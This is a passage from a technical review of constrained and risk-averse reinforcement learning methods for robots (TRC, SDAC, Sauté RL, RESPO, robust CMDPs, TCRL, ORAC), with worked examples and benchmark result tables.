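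TRC also uses no multiplier. Like CPO, it solves a small constrained problem at every update, but it limits predicted CVaR instead of predicted mean cost. If no policy close to the current one meets the limit, the update reduces CVaR regardless of reward.

The CVaR of a policy is hard to predict before the policy has run. Kim and Oh estimate it by reweighting the recorded actions by how much more or less likely the new policy is to take them. They prove, assuming Gaussian costs, that the true CVaR exceeds this estimate by at most an amount that grows with the difference between the old and new policies. The algorithm they implement omits this amount because including it would make the updates very small, so the proof doesn't guarantee that each update is safe.

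The tests of TRC used the Safety Gym goal task with three robots, five seeds and a stricter risk level of α = 0.125. The limit was equivalent to 25 violations per 1,000 steps. On the point robot, measured CVaR was 17 for TRC, 58 for CPO and 167 for WCSAC. On the car, the figures were 16, 41 and 67. WCSAC had the lowest CVaR only on the four-legged robot, at 9 compared with 19 for TRC.

Kim and Oh calculated these figures with the Gaussian formula instead of averaging the worst episodes, so the true values may be higher. But for any cost distribution with the same mean and standard deviation, TRC's CVaR would be at most about 25 to 28 on the three robots, which is still close to its limit.

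The reward results are harder to interpret because Kim and Oh report a score that divides the return by one plus the number of violations, so a higher score can come from more reward or from fewer violations. TRC scored 12.9 on the point robot, against 8.3 for CPO and −0.2 for WCSAC. WCSAC's negative score means that its return was negative, so it was failing at the task itself. Kim and Oh suggest that many early violations had pushed its multiplier too high. In the experiments by Yang and colleagues, the Gaussian version's multiplier was instead too low.

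TRC also transferred from simulation to a real wheeled robot. It completed ten episodes without a collision and earned a reward of 12.5, while CPO collided in four of ten. WCSAC also avoided collisions but earned a reward of −0.6. Ten episodes is a small sample, though. A policy that collides in a quarter of its episodes would still have about a 6 per cent chance of completing all ten without a collision.

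TRC discards its data after each update. *Efficient Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trust Region Conditional Value at Risk* (Kim and Oh, 2022) extends TRC to reuse data from older policies. Adding old data without correction increased violations, because the older policies had visited different states. The extended method corrects its predictions to account for which policy collected the data, and it allows only smaller updates as the current policy moves away from the stored data.

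Kim and Oh isolated the effect of limiting the tail by comparing this method at α = 0.125 with the same method at α = 1, which limits only the mean. The two versions had similar scores overall, though the mean-only version scored higher on HalfCheetah. The tail-limited version had fewer violations during training on three of five tasks and about as many on the other two, where unstable robots made the limit hard to meet.

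### Several constraints at once

A robot may have to avoid obstacles, stay upright and save energy, with a separate limit for each. A trust-region method can then start from a policy so poor that no nearby policy meets every limit. The usual remedy is to fix one violated constraint at a time, which can be slow. The safe distributional actor-critic (SDAC) of Kim and colleagues solves a small optimisation problem to find one update that improves all the violated constraints and keeps the others satisfied. They prove that this method reaches a safe policy in a finite number of updates if the constraints are convex in the policy's parameters, which they generally are not when the policy is a neural network.

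SDAC also trains its cost critic on a blend of one-step targets and targets that use the recorded costs of many steps. One-step targets rely on the critic's prediction for the next state, so errors in that prediction carry over to the current state and can build up. Giving more weight to the many-step targets reduced violations but also reduced reward, because those targets are noisier.

On four Safety Gym tasks with five seeds, SDAC at α = 0.25 met its limit every time and averaged 1.78 times fewer training violations than the next best method. On the car button task, SDAC at α = 1 exceeded its cost limit, while SDAC at α = 0.25 had the highest reward and the fewest violations of any method. A tail limit can evidently help training on that task, although in theory it cannot raise the best possible return. The tests with several constraints, on two four-legged robots and a two-legged one,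 all used α = 1, so they provide no evidence about limiting several tails at once.

SDAC's critic predicts quantiles, but SDAC uses them only to compute a mean and a standard deviation for the Gaussian formula. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that this may reduce uncertainty instead of risk. In the earlier example, 80 spies in 100 cost 15 each and the rest cost nothing, for a score of 22.5. If all 100 cost 15, the standard deviation is zero and the score is 15. The formula therefore gives a better score to the group whose costs are never lower and sometimes higher. CVaR doesn't have this fault, but Kim and colleagues report that estimating it with the extra threshold η can make training unstable.

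### Spectral risk measures

CVaR ignores every outcome outside the worst α fraction and weights those inside it equally. A spectral risk measure lets the designer choose the weights:

ρ(Z) = ∫ w(u) q(u) du, with u running from 0 to 1.

Here q(u) is the u-quantile of cost. The weight w(u) is never negative, never falls as u rises, and averages 1. CVaR sets w to 0 for u up to 1 − α and to 1/α above that. A designer could instead give half the weight to the mean and half to CVaR-0.1. The risk of the 90/10 policy would then be 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 100 = 55.

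Training on such a measure is difficult because it isn't an ordinary average over episodes, the kind of objective most reinforcement learning algorithms can handle. McCarthy and colleagues, whose exploration method ORAC extends WCSAC, describe a solution from earlier work. It replaces the weight function with a step function that has M steps, each with its own threshold. With the thresholds fixed, the measure becomes the expected value of a function of total cost, plus a constant. An inner search finds the best policy for those thresholds, and an outer search looks for the best thresholds. CVaR needs only one step, which gives the minimisation formula with its single threshold η.

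*Beyond CVaR* (2025) alternates in a similar way but applies the measure to return instead of cost. It finds the best policy for a fixed function, then updates the function using the distribution of that policy's returns. With CVaR, the agent needs to track only the remaining threshold, which is an important reason such methods can find the best policy. Other spectral measures do not generally have this property. They give the designer finer control over the tail but make the search harder.

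### A multiplier based on recorded episodes

In WCSAC, λ depends on the cost critic. If the critic underestimates the tail, λ stays low, and the agent has little reason to become safer. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (Safe Langevin SAC, 2026) breaks this dependence. It keeps a quantile critic for updating the policy, but adjusts λ using the total costs of recent episodes:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(CVaR_recent − d)),

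where CVaR_recent is the average of the most costly α fraction of those episodes and η is now a step size. These totals are undiscounted and cover whole episodes, so the multiplier no longer needs a converted budget. In the example where one layout in ten costs 100, CVaR_recent at α = 0.1 would be about 100, and λ would rise.

The policy update still relies on the critic's estimates for individual states. When the robot can see its layout, the critic's CVaR equals the expected cost, so a higher λ only increases the penalty on expected cost. This may make the robot avoid hazards in the high-cost layout, but it also penalises low-cost episodes that do not risk breaching the tail limit. CVaR_recent is also noisy when few episodes fall in the tail, and it mixes the results of several recent policies.

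Across ten Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with five seeds and a cost budget of 25, Safe Langevin SAC had the lowest mean cost on seven (one a tie), including all six with a speed limit. On Ant, it also had the highest return, 3,104 at a mean cost of 3.6, compared with 2,846 at 10.6 for WCSAC. Its advantage was less clear in navigation. On PointGoal1, its return of 11.0 and cost of 16.9 both fell between those of SAC-Lagrangian (15.0 and 20.0) and WCSAC (5.5 and 3.2).

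These are mean costs, so they are only indirect evidence about the tail. On the HalfCheetah, Humanoid and Swimmer tasks, the mean was at most 2.4. Since CVaR-0.1 cannot exceed ten times the mean, it was within 25 in the episodes tested. The results on the other seven tasks are not enough to determine whether it was within 25 there too. Safe Langevin SAC also trains several reward critics with added noise to improve exploration, so its lead over WCSAC may not come from the new multiplier.

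In a driving simulator, the cost limit was 0.1 per episode, and each collision or departure from the road added a cost of 1. Safe Langevin SAC and WCSAC did better than the other methods, but random traffic kept every method's average cost above the limit.

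## Limits for every episode, every state or every model

A CVaR limit still permits a few episodes to go far over budget, and it protects a robot only if the real world behaves like its training environment. Some researchers therefore require that no episode exceed the budget, or that the agent stay out of states where it can no longer avoid a violation. Others require the limit to hold under the worst plausible model of the environment. This last requirement usually applies to mean cost rather than the average cost of the worst episodes, so it may be stricter or looser than a CVaR limit.

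### Adding the unspent budget to the state

*Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) enforces the almost-sure constraint by changing the environment rather than the learning algorithm. The agent observes its remaining budget, b, along with the usual state, and each step's cost reduces b. Once b is negative, a penalty of −n replaces the agent's reward at every step.

Suppose a robot has 2 of its 25 units left at step 400, and the direct route to the goal takes three steps through a hazard zone.

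| Step | Cost | Budget left afterwards | What the agent receives at the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 1 | 1 | Ordinary reward |
| 401 | 1 | 0 | Ordinary reward |
| 402 | 1 | −1 | −n, and the same at every later step |

With n = 1, the robot loses 598 points over the rest of the episode and gets no reward for reaching more goals. If it had started with 5 units left, it would have exited the zone with 2 and continued as usual.

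Sootla and colleagues prove that if the penalty is infinite, any optimal policy with a finite score also solves the almost-sure problem. Training needs a finite n. Under mild continuity conditions, the best score for finite n approaches the infinite-penalty score as n grows, but at any particular n, some risks still raise the expected score. With n = 1, a shortcut that earns one extra point is still worthwhile if it has a one-in-10,000 chance of causing the violation above, because the expected penalty is only 0.06 points. In a double-pendulum balancing task, raising n from 0 to 100 reduced the number of outlying episodes, but some returned at values of 10,000 and above, which Sootla and colleagues attribute to numerical problems.

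The penalty is also the same whether the agent is 1 unit over budget or 900, so an agent already over budget has no reason to limit further damage.

The method changes only the environment, so it works with PPO, TRPO, SAC and algorithms that learn a model of the environment. One policy can also handle many budgets, since the budget is the starting value of b. Sootla and colleagues trained a policy with budgets drawn at random between 5 and 100, and it kept to budgets of 40 and 80 in later tests. When they hid b from the agent on the double pendulum, it left part of the budget unused as a safety margin, and its performance fell.

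Their navigation test used a point robot, one fixed hazard zone and a budget of 20. The episode ended when the robot reached the goal. The figures below come from training episodes.

| Method | Return | Mean cost | 90% of episodes cost at most | 99% of episodes cost at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO, no constraint | 2.89 | 16.2 | 52 | 55 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 2.96 | 19.2 | 52 | 55 |
| TRPO with a CVaR-0.01 limit | 2.90 | 0.9 | 0 | 33 |
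| Sauté TRPO | 2.77 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

Unconstrained TRPO already met the limit on mean cost, so the Lagrangian version had no violation to correct. Both had many episodes with costs above twice the budget. Sauté TRPO eliminated almost all of these episodes, but its return was about 6 per cent lower than TRPO-Lagrangian's. The CVaR-limited agent came close, but its worst 1 per cent of episodes had costs of at least 33, so it did not meet its own limit.

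Sauté TRPO was not perfectly safe either. Its mean cost was 0.19, and at most 1 per cent of episodes had any cost, so those episodes averaged about 19 or more. With a car robot the mean was 0.22, and the same calculation gives about 22 or more, so at least one episode must have cost more than 20. Still, CVaR-0.1 is at most ten times the mean, or about 2, which is far below the budget.

The robot gave up little reward for safety in this test because it could learn where the zone was and drive round it. Sootla and colleagues fixed the zone's position to avoid layouts that no policy could solve. PointGoal1 is a harder test of the same idea because its hazards move every episode. A later section covers the 2026 results for it.

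### How hard the exact problem is

An almost-sure constraint applies to the total cost at the end of an episode. In *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, McMahan and Zhu (2023) study a stricter anytime constraint, which requires the running total to stay within the budget at every step. The two are the same when costs can't be negative, but they can differ when some costs are negative, as when a car refuels on the way. If a car starts with a full 40-litre tank, a route that burns 50 litres and then takes on 30 has a total of only 20, but the car runs out of fuel before it can refuel.

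McMahan and Zhu prove that finding the best policy under an anytime constraint is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in time that grows polynomially with the problem's size. It is NP-hard even with one state, two actions and no randomness, because this case includes the knapsack problem, a standard NP-hard problem. At each step the agent either skips an item or takes it, gaining its value and adding its weight to a total that must stay within the budget.

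An expected-cost limit avoids the difficulty because the agent can take an action with some probability. Suppose a single action earns 100 points and costs 10. With an expected-cost budget of 9.99, the agent can take the action 99.9 per cent of the time and earn 99.9 points on average. An anytime budget of 10 permits the action, but a budget of 9.99 forbids it, so the best return drops from 100 to zero. Such jumps rule out linear programming, the usual exact method for small problems with an expected-cost limit.

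Finding even one policy that satisfies two or more anytime constraints is NP-hard. An efficient algorithm therefore can't guarantee even a loose approximation of the best return while strictly meeting every limit. But *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2024) gives an efficient scheme for computing near-optimal policies under a single expected-cost, almost-sure or anytime constraint.

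These results describe the hardest cases, and the benchmark tasks are not hard in this particular way. McMahan and Zhu show that the agent needs to remember only the current state and its total cost so far, and never needs to choose at random. If each violation costs 1 and the budget is 25, there are just 26 permitted totals, from 0 to 25, so adding the total makes the problem at most 26 times larger. The number of totals explodes only when costs have many decimal places. (A robot's continuous positions and sensor readings make its task hard for other reasons, and these proofs mostly concern problems with a finite list of states.)

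For costs with many decimal places, McMahan and Zhu round each step's cost down to a multiple of a small unit. In an episode of 1,000 steps with a unit of 0.001, rounding lowers the total cost by at most 1. The resulting policy has at least as high a return as the best policy that keeps to the budget, but it may exceed the budget by up to 1. Running the same algorithm with the budget lowered by 1 guarantees the original limit, though the return may be much lower because of the jumps described above.

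On random knapsack problems, the exact algorithm took about a minute for 15 steps. The rounded version, allowed to exceed the budget by 10 per cent, took 2 seconds for 100 steps. Lowering the budget to compensate for the possible overrun made little difference to the return, even in the worst of ten trials.

*Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, 2025) extends the approach to chance constraints and to mixtures of different limits. At each step, the algorithm divides the remaining allowance among the states that could come next and rounds the allowances to keep their number manageable. The policy earns at least the best permitted return and exceeds each limit by at most a chosen ε. For a chance constraint, the probability of going over the budget may therefore be up to ε higher than the designer asked for. The costs must not be too large, and the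 number of constraints must be fixed in advance.

This was the first polynomial-time guarantee for chance constraints, but the method is far from practical. With one constraint, the bound on running time grows with the sixth power of the number of states and the seventh power of the episode length, so doubling the episode length multiplies the bound by 128.

### Estimating whether a violation is still avoidable

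A robot heading fast towards a hazard zone may be unable to stop in time, even if it has incurred no cost yet. Reachability methods train a critic to recognise such states. In *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Ganai, Gong and colleagues (2023) call a state safe if no violation is happening there, and feasible for a policy if following that policy from there never leads to a violation.

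The RESPO method estimates p(s), the probability that even the safest policy will commit a violation from state s onward. If s is a violation, p(s) is 1. Otherwise it is the average of p over the possible next states. If the robot would skid into the zone one time in five and otherwise stop safely, p is 0.2. To make the estimates converge, training multiplies the next state's p by γ, which understates the probability of distant violations. With γ = 0.99, a certain violation 50 steps ahead gives a p of only 0.61.

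RESPO then favours actions with a high value of:

(1 − p)(Q − λQ_c) − pQ_c,

where Q is the predicted future reward and Q_c the predicted future cost. When p is 0, this is the ordinary Lagrangian score, with a cost limit of zero. When p is 1, reward drops out and the agent tries only to minimise the damage. Between these extremes the agent blends the two aims. Take λ = 2 and p = 0.9, and compare an action with Q = 10 and Q_c = 2 with a more careful one that has Q = 4 and Q_c = 1. The ordinary Lagrangian score favours the first by 6 to 2. RESPO gives them −1.2 and −0.7, and so prefers the careful action.

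An earlier method, reachability constrained reinforcement learning (RCRL), also pursues reward in feasible states, but in infeasible states it minimises only the largest single violation. An agent can therefore keep committing smaller violations without further penalty. RESPO instead counts the whole discounted cost. Ganai and colleagues prove that, in a deterministic environment with γ close enough to 1, RESPO's best policy will get from an infeasible state back to a feasible one if any policy can, and will do so at the lowest discounted cost. In a small test with a moving point, RESPO left the infeasible region while RCRL stayed in it.

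Ganai and colleagues prove that, for random environments, training converges to a locally optimal policy for RESPO's objective. The proof assumes a finite problem, smooth function approximators and a single policy that can avoid violations from every starting state where they are avoidable. The reward and cost critics must learn fastest, followed by the policy, p and λ in that order. The survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that p describes the safest policy only as closely as the finite multiplier λ allows. Ganai and colleagues derive a value of λ large enough to put safety first. For rewards of at most 1, costs of 0 or 1, episodes of 1,000 steps and γ = 0.99, their formula gives at least 2.3 million.

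Convergence also reveals little about the tail of the cost distribution. If even the safest policy has a 30 per cent chance of a violation from some starting state, the objective weights reward by 0.7 in that state and sets no limit on the cost.

The experiments compared average return and cost over five seeds. On a button-pressing task with moving obstacles, RCRL had a slightly higher return than RESPO but over three times as many violations. On a version of HalfCheetah that forbids the robot from going too far left, RESPO had zero cost and the highest return of any safe method. However, reward and safety conflict little in that task, since the robot earns reward for distance in either direction and can run to the right.

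Ganai and colleagues also ranked several limits by training a separate p for each. Two drones had to pass through a narrow tunnel without hitting the wall, while staying neither too close together nor too far apart. RESPO gave priority to avoiding the wall and let the drones break the distance limits briefly so that one could wait for the other. Drones trained with methods that combined the limits in a single weighted sum hit the wall.

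### The worst model for reward and the worst for cost

A robust constrained Markov decision process replaces the single model of the environment with a set of candidates, 𝒫. With R(π, P) for expected return under model P and C(π, P) for expected cost, a designer who wants both guarantees would solve:

maximise min over P in 𝒫 of R(π, P), subject to max over P in 𝒫 of C(π, P) ≤ d.

The model with the lowest reward need not be the one with the highest cost. Suppose a robot might be working on any of three floors. On the sticky floor it barely moves, so it reaches neither goals nor hazards. On the slippery floor it slides quickly through both.

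| Floor | Return | Cost | Return − 0.1 × cost | Return − 1 × cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 10 | 5 | 9.5 | 5 |
| Sticky | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Slippery | 12 | 40 | 8 | −28 |

The policy earns its lowest reward on the sticky floor. A designer who tested the cost limit only there would approve the policy, even though its cost exceeds a budget of 25 on the slippery floor.

In *Robust Lagrangian and Adversarial Policy Gradient for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, Bossens (2023) criticises an earlier algorithm for finding the worst model for either reward or cost and using it for both. The robust Lagrangian method instead searches for the model with the lowest R − λC, so the choice depends on the multiplier λ. In the example, it trains on the sticky floor when λ is below 0.3 and on the slippery floor above 0.3.

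This can fail if λ starts too low. The cost is zero on the sticky floor, so λ falls further, and training never uses the slippery floor as long as the policy stays the same. Bossens starts λ at 1 or 50, which makes this failure less likely. Checking the limit against a separate worst-case model for cost would avoid the problem.

Bossens's second method, Adversarial RCPG, trains another network as an adversary that tries to minimize R − λC by choosing where each action leads. The adversary starts from the model estimated from data and moves away gradually, and a second multiplier keeps it close to that model.

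For each state and action, the set 𝒫 contains every distribution over next states within a certain distance of the observed frequencies, and this distance shrinks as data accumulate. The true model is in the set with 90 per cent confidence, so a policy that met the limit under every model in the set would meet it in reality with the same confidence. Bossens proves that the updates follow the gradient of the intended objective, but does not prove that they end at such a policy. The limit also applies only to mean cost.

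The tests covered one inventory problem and two small grids. In the first grid, the robot had 200 steps to reach a goal and a budget of 3 for entering marked cells. The second grid had a budget of 0.4, and some of its cells were ten times as costly as others. Bossens trained each method 20 times and tested it in changed conditions, such as a lower chance that a move succeeds. The score was the return minus 500 for each unit of mean cost above the budget.

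| What the method trains against | Inventory | First grid | Second grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| The estimated model only | −3,977 | −134 | −259 |
| The worst model for reward | −3,843 | −4,826 | −276 |
| The worst model for cost | −7,812 | −200 | −31 |
| The worst model for R − λC | 32 | −191 | −317 |
| A gradually learned adversary | −3,059 | −77 | −48 |

A different method did best on each task, and only the adversary came first or second on all three. In the first grid, the adversary kept the mean cost within budget and reached the goal about as well as an agent with no constraint. Preparing for the worst reward in that grid did much worse than not preparing at all, as the floor example would suggest. The scores varied so much between runs, however, that the size of the gap is uncertain.

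In a harsher test on the second grid, half of all moves failed, and each failure sent the robot in the most damaging direction. The best score was −1,259. If each of the 100 steps loses one point, as the other scores suggest, even the best method went over budget by more than 2 units on average. Robust training had made the robot safer but did not keep it within budget under every disturbance.

### Corrupted observations

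In *TCRL*, Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026) take the worst case over what the agent observes, while the environment stays the same. An attacker may shift each sensor reading by up to a fixed amount. The shift can change only by a limited amount from one step to the next, so the error drifts in a consistent direction and can do more harm than random noise.

TCRL trains a cost critic that assumes the most harmful reading at every future step:

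Q_c(s, a) = c + γE[max over a′ of Q_c(s′, a′)],

where a′ ranges over the actions the policy might take in the next state, s′, if an attacker shifted its reading. Suppose a car would normally brake at s′, with a future cost of 1, but some permitted reading would make it accelerate, with a future cost of 12. An ordinary critic uses 1 and this one uses 12. The method can therefore limit worst-case cost without training an attacker.

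Xu and colleagues prove that, for a deterministic policy, the exact solution of this equation is the highest expected cost that any attack within the permitted shift can cause. The result covers drifting attacks, which are a subset of the permitted attacks. However, a trained network only approximates the solution, and the expected cost is still a mean over episodes.

TCRL adds two limits on the pattern of rewards that are meant to make the agent harder for an attacker to predict. One keeps the correlation between successive rewards low, and the other prevents sudden changes in how varied the rewards are.

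The main comparison used PPO with a PID-controlled multiplier on four simple robot tasks, with ten seeds and 50 episodes per result. These are the figures for a ball that must roll fast without crossing a boundary or breaking a speed limit.

| Training | Return, no attack | Cost, no attack | Return, drifting attack | Cost, drifting attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 1,132 | 4.6 | 1,058 | 241.5 |
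| Against a cost-maximising attacker | 1,008 | 0 | 962 | 29.3 |
| TCRL | 1,032 | 0 | 1,155 | 1.6 |

Without an attack, TCRL's return was about 9 per cent lower than the undefended agent's. Under the drifting attack, TCRL had by far the lowest cost. Most of this advantage comes from the cost critic, since the cost rose to 27.6 when Xu and colleagues removed the critic.

On all four tasks, TCRL incurred more cost under an older attack that maximises predicted cost than under the drifting attack. The drifting attack was therefore not the worst case, although Xu and colleagues call it that. When a ball had to circle a hazard, for example, TCRL's mean cost was 15.6 under the older attack and 3.8 under the drifting one. The drifting attack is also meant to lower return, but it raised TCRL's return on every task. Xu and colleagues say that the agent acts cautiously in normal conditions and that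 this strategy helps it under attack. A stronger attacker might still have lowered its return.

### Passive agents and impossible limits

The common objection to all these limits is that an agent can satisfy them most easily by doing nothing. Something close to this happened in Bossens's first grid. The agents that trained against the worst model for cost avoided the marked cells for all 200 steps and never reached the goal, so they scored exactly −200 in every run.

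One cause is a shortage of data. In a grid of 25 cells with four actions, Bossens's formula does not restrict the outcome of an action that the robot has tried 12 times or fewer. In the worst model, any such move can take the robot straight to the most costly cell, so moving towards the goal looks pointless.

Bossens replies that the adversary should start mild and grow harsher, so that the agent learns the task before it has to handle the worst case. The result for the gradual adversary in the first grid supports this. But in the second grid, which had a smaller set of models and shorter episodes, the agents that faced the worst model for cost from the start did best. The harm from starting with the worst case seems to depend on the size of the set of models.

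A cost limit of zero also makes agents passive, but for a different reason. Cost can't fall below this limit, so the Lagrangian method never lowers λ, and every unlucky violation makes the agent permanently more cautious. Ganai and colleagues found that PPO-Lagrangian with a limit of zero had few violations but almost no reward.

RESPO multiplies each increase in λ by 1 − p, so that violations the agent could not have avoided hardly raise λ. This kept its return much higher in the same tests, but the method depends on careful tuning. When Ganai and colleagues raised or lowered the learning rate of p tenfold, the return fell by about half, and with a hundredfold change it was close to zero.

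Sometimes no policy can meet the limit. If random noise in a robot's motors could push it into a hazard zone from anywhere on the floor, every policy has some chance of a violation, so none can meet an almost-sure limit of zero. Ganai and colleagues argue that a yes-or-no test of feasibility is impractical in such environments, so they estimate a probability instead. Sootla and colleagues concede that the almost-sure constraint can be too restrictive and leave the choice to the designer. However, the designer may not learn that the limit is impossible. McMahan and Zhu's exact algorithm reports that such a problem has no solution, but Sauté RL with a finite penalty still returns a policy, and the designer can tell that it breaks the limit only by checking its recorded costs.

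## Optimistic exploration under a worst-case constraint

An agent can also end up passive because training never finds a much better policy that its limit permits. McCarthy and colleagues argue that a CVaR limit makes this failure more likely. Their remedy, Optimistic Risk-averse Actor-Critic (ORAC, 2025), steers the agent towards actions for which its critics' estimates are uncertain. It clearly helped in a small maze and in a building-control task, but made little difference in robot navigation.

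### How caution can stop an agent from learning

In GuardedMaze, the long path has a cost of 4 in every episode, which is within the budget of 5. Suppose the cost critic predicts 8 early in training, when it has little data. The policy update steers the agent away from the path, so the agent collects no more data there and the prediction stays wrong. If the critic had predicted 2, the agent would have taken the path, recorded a cost of 4 and corrected the error. Overestimates of cost therefore tend to last longer than underestimates.

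McCarthy and colleagues found that WCSAC, which limits CVaR, sometimes learned to take neither path. This can reduce return more than the limit itself does. With the path lengths assumed earlier, the agent loses 16 points by taking the long path instead of the short one, and another 22 by standing still. They attribute this failure to overestimates of the long path's cost, but they infer this from the agent's behaviour and do not compare the critic's predictions with the true cost.

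*Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2022), which introduced the maze, gives a different explanation. It studies agents that maximise the average of their worst returns, with the guard's fee deducted from the return. The usual algorithm runs a batch of episodes and learns only from the worst α fraction, here a twentieth. Early in training, most episodes never reach the goal and have the same low return. The worst twentieth then all have the same return, so the algorithm has nothing to learn from, and it discards any successful trip along the long path because the return was too high. Greenberg and colleagues call this "blindness to success".

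They also show that if a fraction β of episodes tie for the lowest return and each update uses a batch of N episodes, the chance that training escapes within n updates is at most n·exp(−2N(β − α)²). With α = 0.05, β = 0.25 and N = 400, that chance is below one in ten million even after a million updates. To address this, they start with the risk level α at 1 and lower it gradually, while sampling dangerous conditions more often.

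WCSAC applies CVaR only to cost and learns about reward from all its stored experience, so blindness to success does not directly explain its failures. The maze's scoring may contribute, however, because it penalizes only the first 32 steps. *Return Capping* (2025) points out that, with this cap, never reaching the goal has a better CVaR of return than taking the short path. Its experiments remove the cap, but McCarthy and colleagues kept it, which may make giving up more common.

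Exploration can be too cautious even without a cost limit. *Better Exploration with Optimistic Actor-Critic* (Ciosek, Loftin and colleagues, 2019) describes two weaknesses of SAC, the algorithm underneath WCSAC. SAC trains its policy on the lower of two reward predictions, so the policy can settle on an action that looks best only because the critics underestimate the alternatives. SAC also samples actions equally on both sides of its current average action, although earlier policies have usually explored one side already. The paper adds a second policy, used only to collect data, whose average action is shifted towards higher optimistic estimates of reward. ORAC adds cost to this method.

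### How ORAC chooses an exploratory action

ORAC trains two reward critics and several cost critics on the same experience. Each critic starts from different random weights, so their predictions differ most where data are scarce. At every step, the method does the following:

1. It computes an upper bound on reward, Q⁺ = m + β_R × s, where m is the mean of the reward critics' predictions and s is their standard deviation.
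2. It computes a lower bound on tail cost, Γ⁻. For each quantile of future cost, it takes the mean prediction minus β_C standard deviations, then averages these values over the worst α fraction of quantiles.
3. It adjusts the multiplier: λ′ = max(0, λ − (d′ − Γ⁻)), where d′ is the limit on the critics' cost estimate. If the optimistic tail cost is below the limit, cost counts for less during exploration. If it is above, cost counts for more.
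4. It finds the direction, g, in which a small change of action most increases Q⁺ − λ′Γ⁻, and shifts the policy's average action, μ, accordingly: μ_E = μ + δΣg / √(gᵀΣg). Here Σ is the variance of the policy's actions and δ sets the size of the shift. The agent then samples an action around μ_E.

Suppose the limit is 5, λ is 6, β_R is 3 and β_C is 2. The policy currently favours a familiar action with a predicted reward of 5 and no cost. For an unfamiliar action, the two reward critics predict 4 and 8, and two cost critics predict tail costs of 5 and 9. An ordinary cautious score uses the lower reward and the average cost, which gives 4 − 6 × 7 = −38 for the unfamiliar action and 5 for the familiar one.

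ORAC's upper bound on the unfamiliar action's reward is 6 + 3 × 2 = 12, and its lower bound on the cost is 7 − 2 × 2 = 3. Since the familiar action has no cost, the adjusted multiplier is 6 − 5 = 1. The unfamiliar action now scores 12 − 3 = 9, so it beats the familiar one. In practice, ORAC follows the slope of the score from the current action instead of comparing separate actions, so it can miss a good action that lies beyond a bad one.

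With a single action dimension, the formula in step 4 always moves the average by δ standard deviations, even if the critics' estimates barely differ between actions. McCarthy and colleagues start δ at 4 and reduce it steadily to zero over training, so exploration is strongly optimistic at first and ordinary by the end. The adjustment in step 3 subtracts a cost from λ, which is measured in reward per unit of cost, so the strength of the adjustment depends on how a task scales reward and cost.

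Only data collection is optimistic. The updates to the policy, the critics and λ are the same as in WCSAC, and the final agent acts without the shift. A wrong guess about an action can therefore cause damage during training, but the resulting data should correct the critics before the final policy depends on them.

### Finding the long path

In GuardedMaze, McCarthy and colleagues trained each method for 500,000 steps with ten seeds and α = 0.05. In the average step counts below, each failed run counts as 500,000 steps.

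| Guard probability | Method | Runs that learned the long path | Average steps needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | SAC-Lagrangian | 0% | – |
| 0.15 | WCSAC | 60% | 308,000 |
| 0.15 | ORAC | 100% | 230,000 |
| 0.10 | SAC-Lagrangian | 0% | – |
| 0.10 | WCSAC | 30% | 425,000 |
| 0.10 | ORAC | 80% | 263,000 |

SAC-Lagrangian has zeros because it limits mean cost, which permits the short path, and it took that path in every run. The zeros therefore don't show poor exploration, so ORAC is better compared with WCSAC. If the two were equally good, a gap this large in ORAC's favour would occur by chance between 3 and 5 per cent of the time at each guard probability. The gap appeared at both probabilities, which is good evidence that optimism helps here.

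ORAC's advantage over WCSAC is mainly that it fails less often; the evidence on speed is less clear. At a guard probability of 0.15, WCSAC averaged about 180,000 steps when its four failed runs are excluded and only the six successful ones are counted, fewer than ORAC's 230,000. At 0.10, the successful runs took about 250,000 steps for WCSAC and 204,000 for ORAC.

In early experiments, agents got stuck in the upper right corner of the maze, so McCarthy and colleagues also gave both methods a 1-point bonus there to encourage exploration of the long path. A designer would need to already know the safe route to place such a bonus.

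### Small differences in navigation

The second test used PointGoal1 and PointButton1 with a cost budget of 10 per 400-step episode. This allows the same cost per step as the usual budget of 25 per 1,000 steps, but each step covers more simulated time, so scores are not comparable with those from the standard tasks. McCarthy and colleagues trained ten seeds of each method for 5 million steps and ran 100 evaluation episodes per seed. The number after a method's name is its risk level in training.

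| Task | Method | Return | Mean cost | CVaR-0.5 | CVaR-0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | SAC-Lagrangian | 35.1 ± 0.6 | 15.5 | 25.4 ± 6.4 | 31.0 ± 6.9 |
| PointGoal1 | WCSAC, 0.5 | 33.8 ± 0.5 | 5.0 | 8.7 ± 2.0 | 11.9 ± 3.2 |
| PointGoal1 | ORAC, 0.5 | 34.2 ± 1.2 | 4.9 | 8.9 ± 1.5 | 12.4 ± 2.0 |
| PointGoal1 | WCSAC, 0.25 | 32.1 ± 1.3 | 3.9 | 7.2 ± 2.5 | 10.6 ± 5.4 |
| PointGoal1 | ORAC, 0.25 | 32.8 ± 2.4 | 3.9 | 7.2 ± 1.9 | 10.0 ± 2.9 |
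| PointButton1 | SAC-Lagrangian | 14.6 ± 4.7 | 19.7 | 29.4 ± 6.3 | 36.1 ± 8.6 |
| PointButton1 | WCSAC, 0.5 | 14.2 ± 3.5 | 6.7 | 11.9 ± 2.8 | 16.5 ± 6.0 |
| PointButton1 | ORAC, 0.5 | 13.9 ± 2.7 | 5.4 | 9.6 ± 3.5 | 13.2 ± 5.2 |
| PointButton1 | WCSAC, 0.25 | 10.1 ± 3.7 | 4.7 | 8.3 ± 1.5 | 11.4 ± 2.8 |
| PointButton1 | ORAC, 0.25 | 11.2 ± 3.1 | 4.7 | 8.7 ± 3.0 | 12.7 ± 4.7 |

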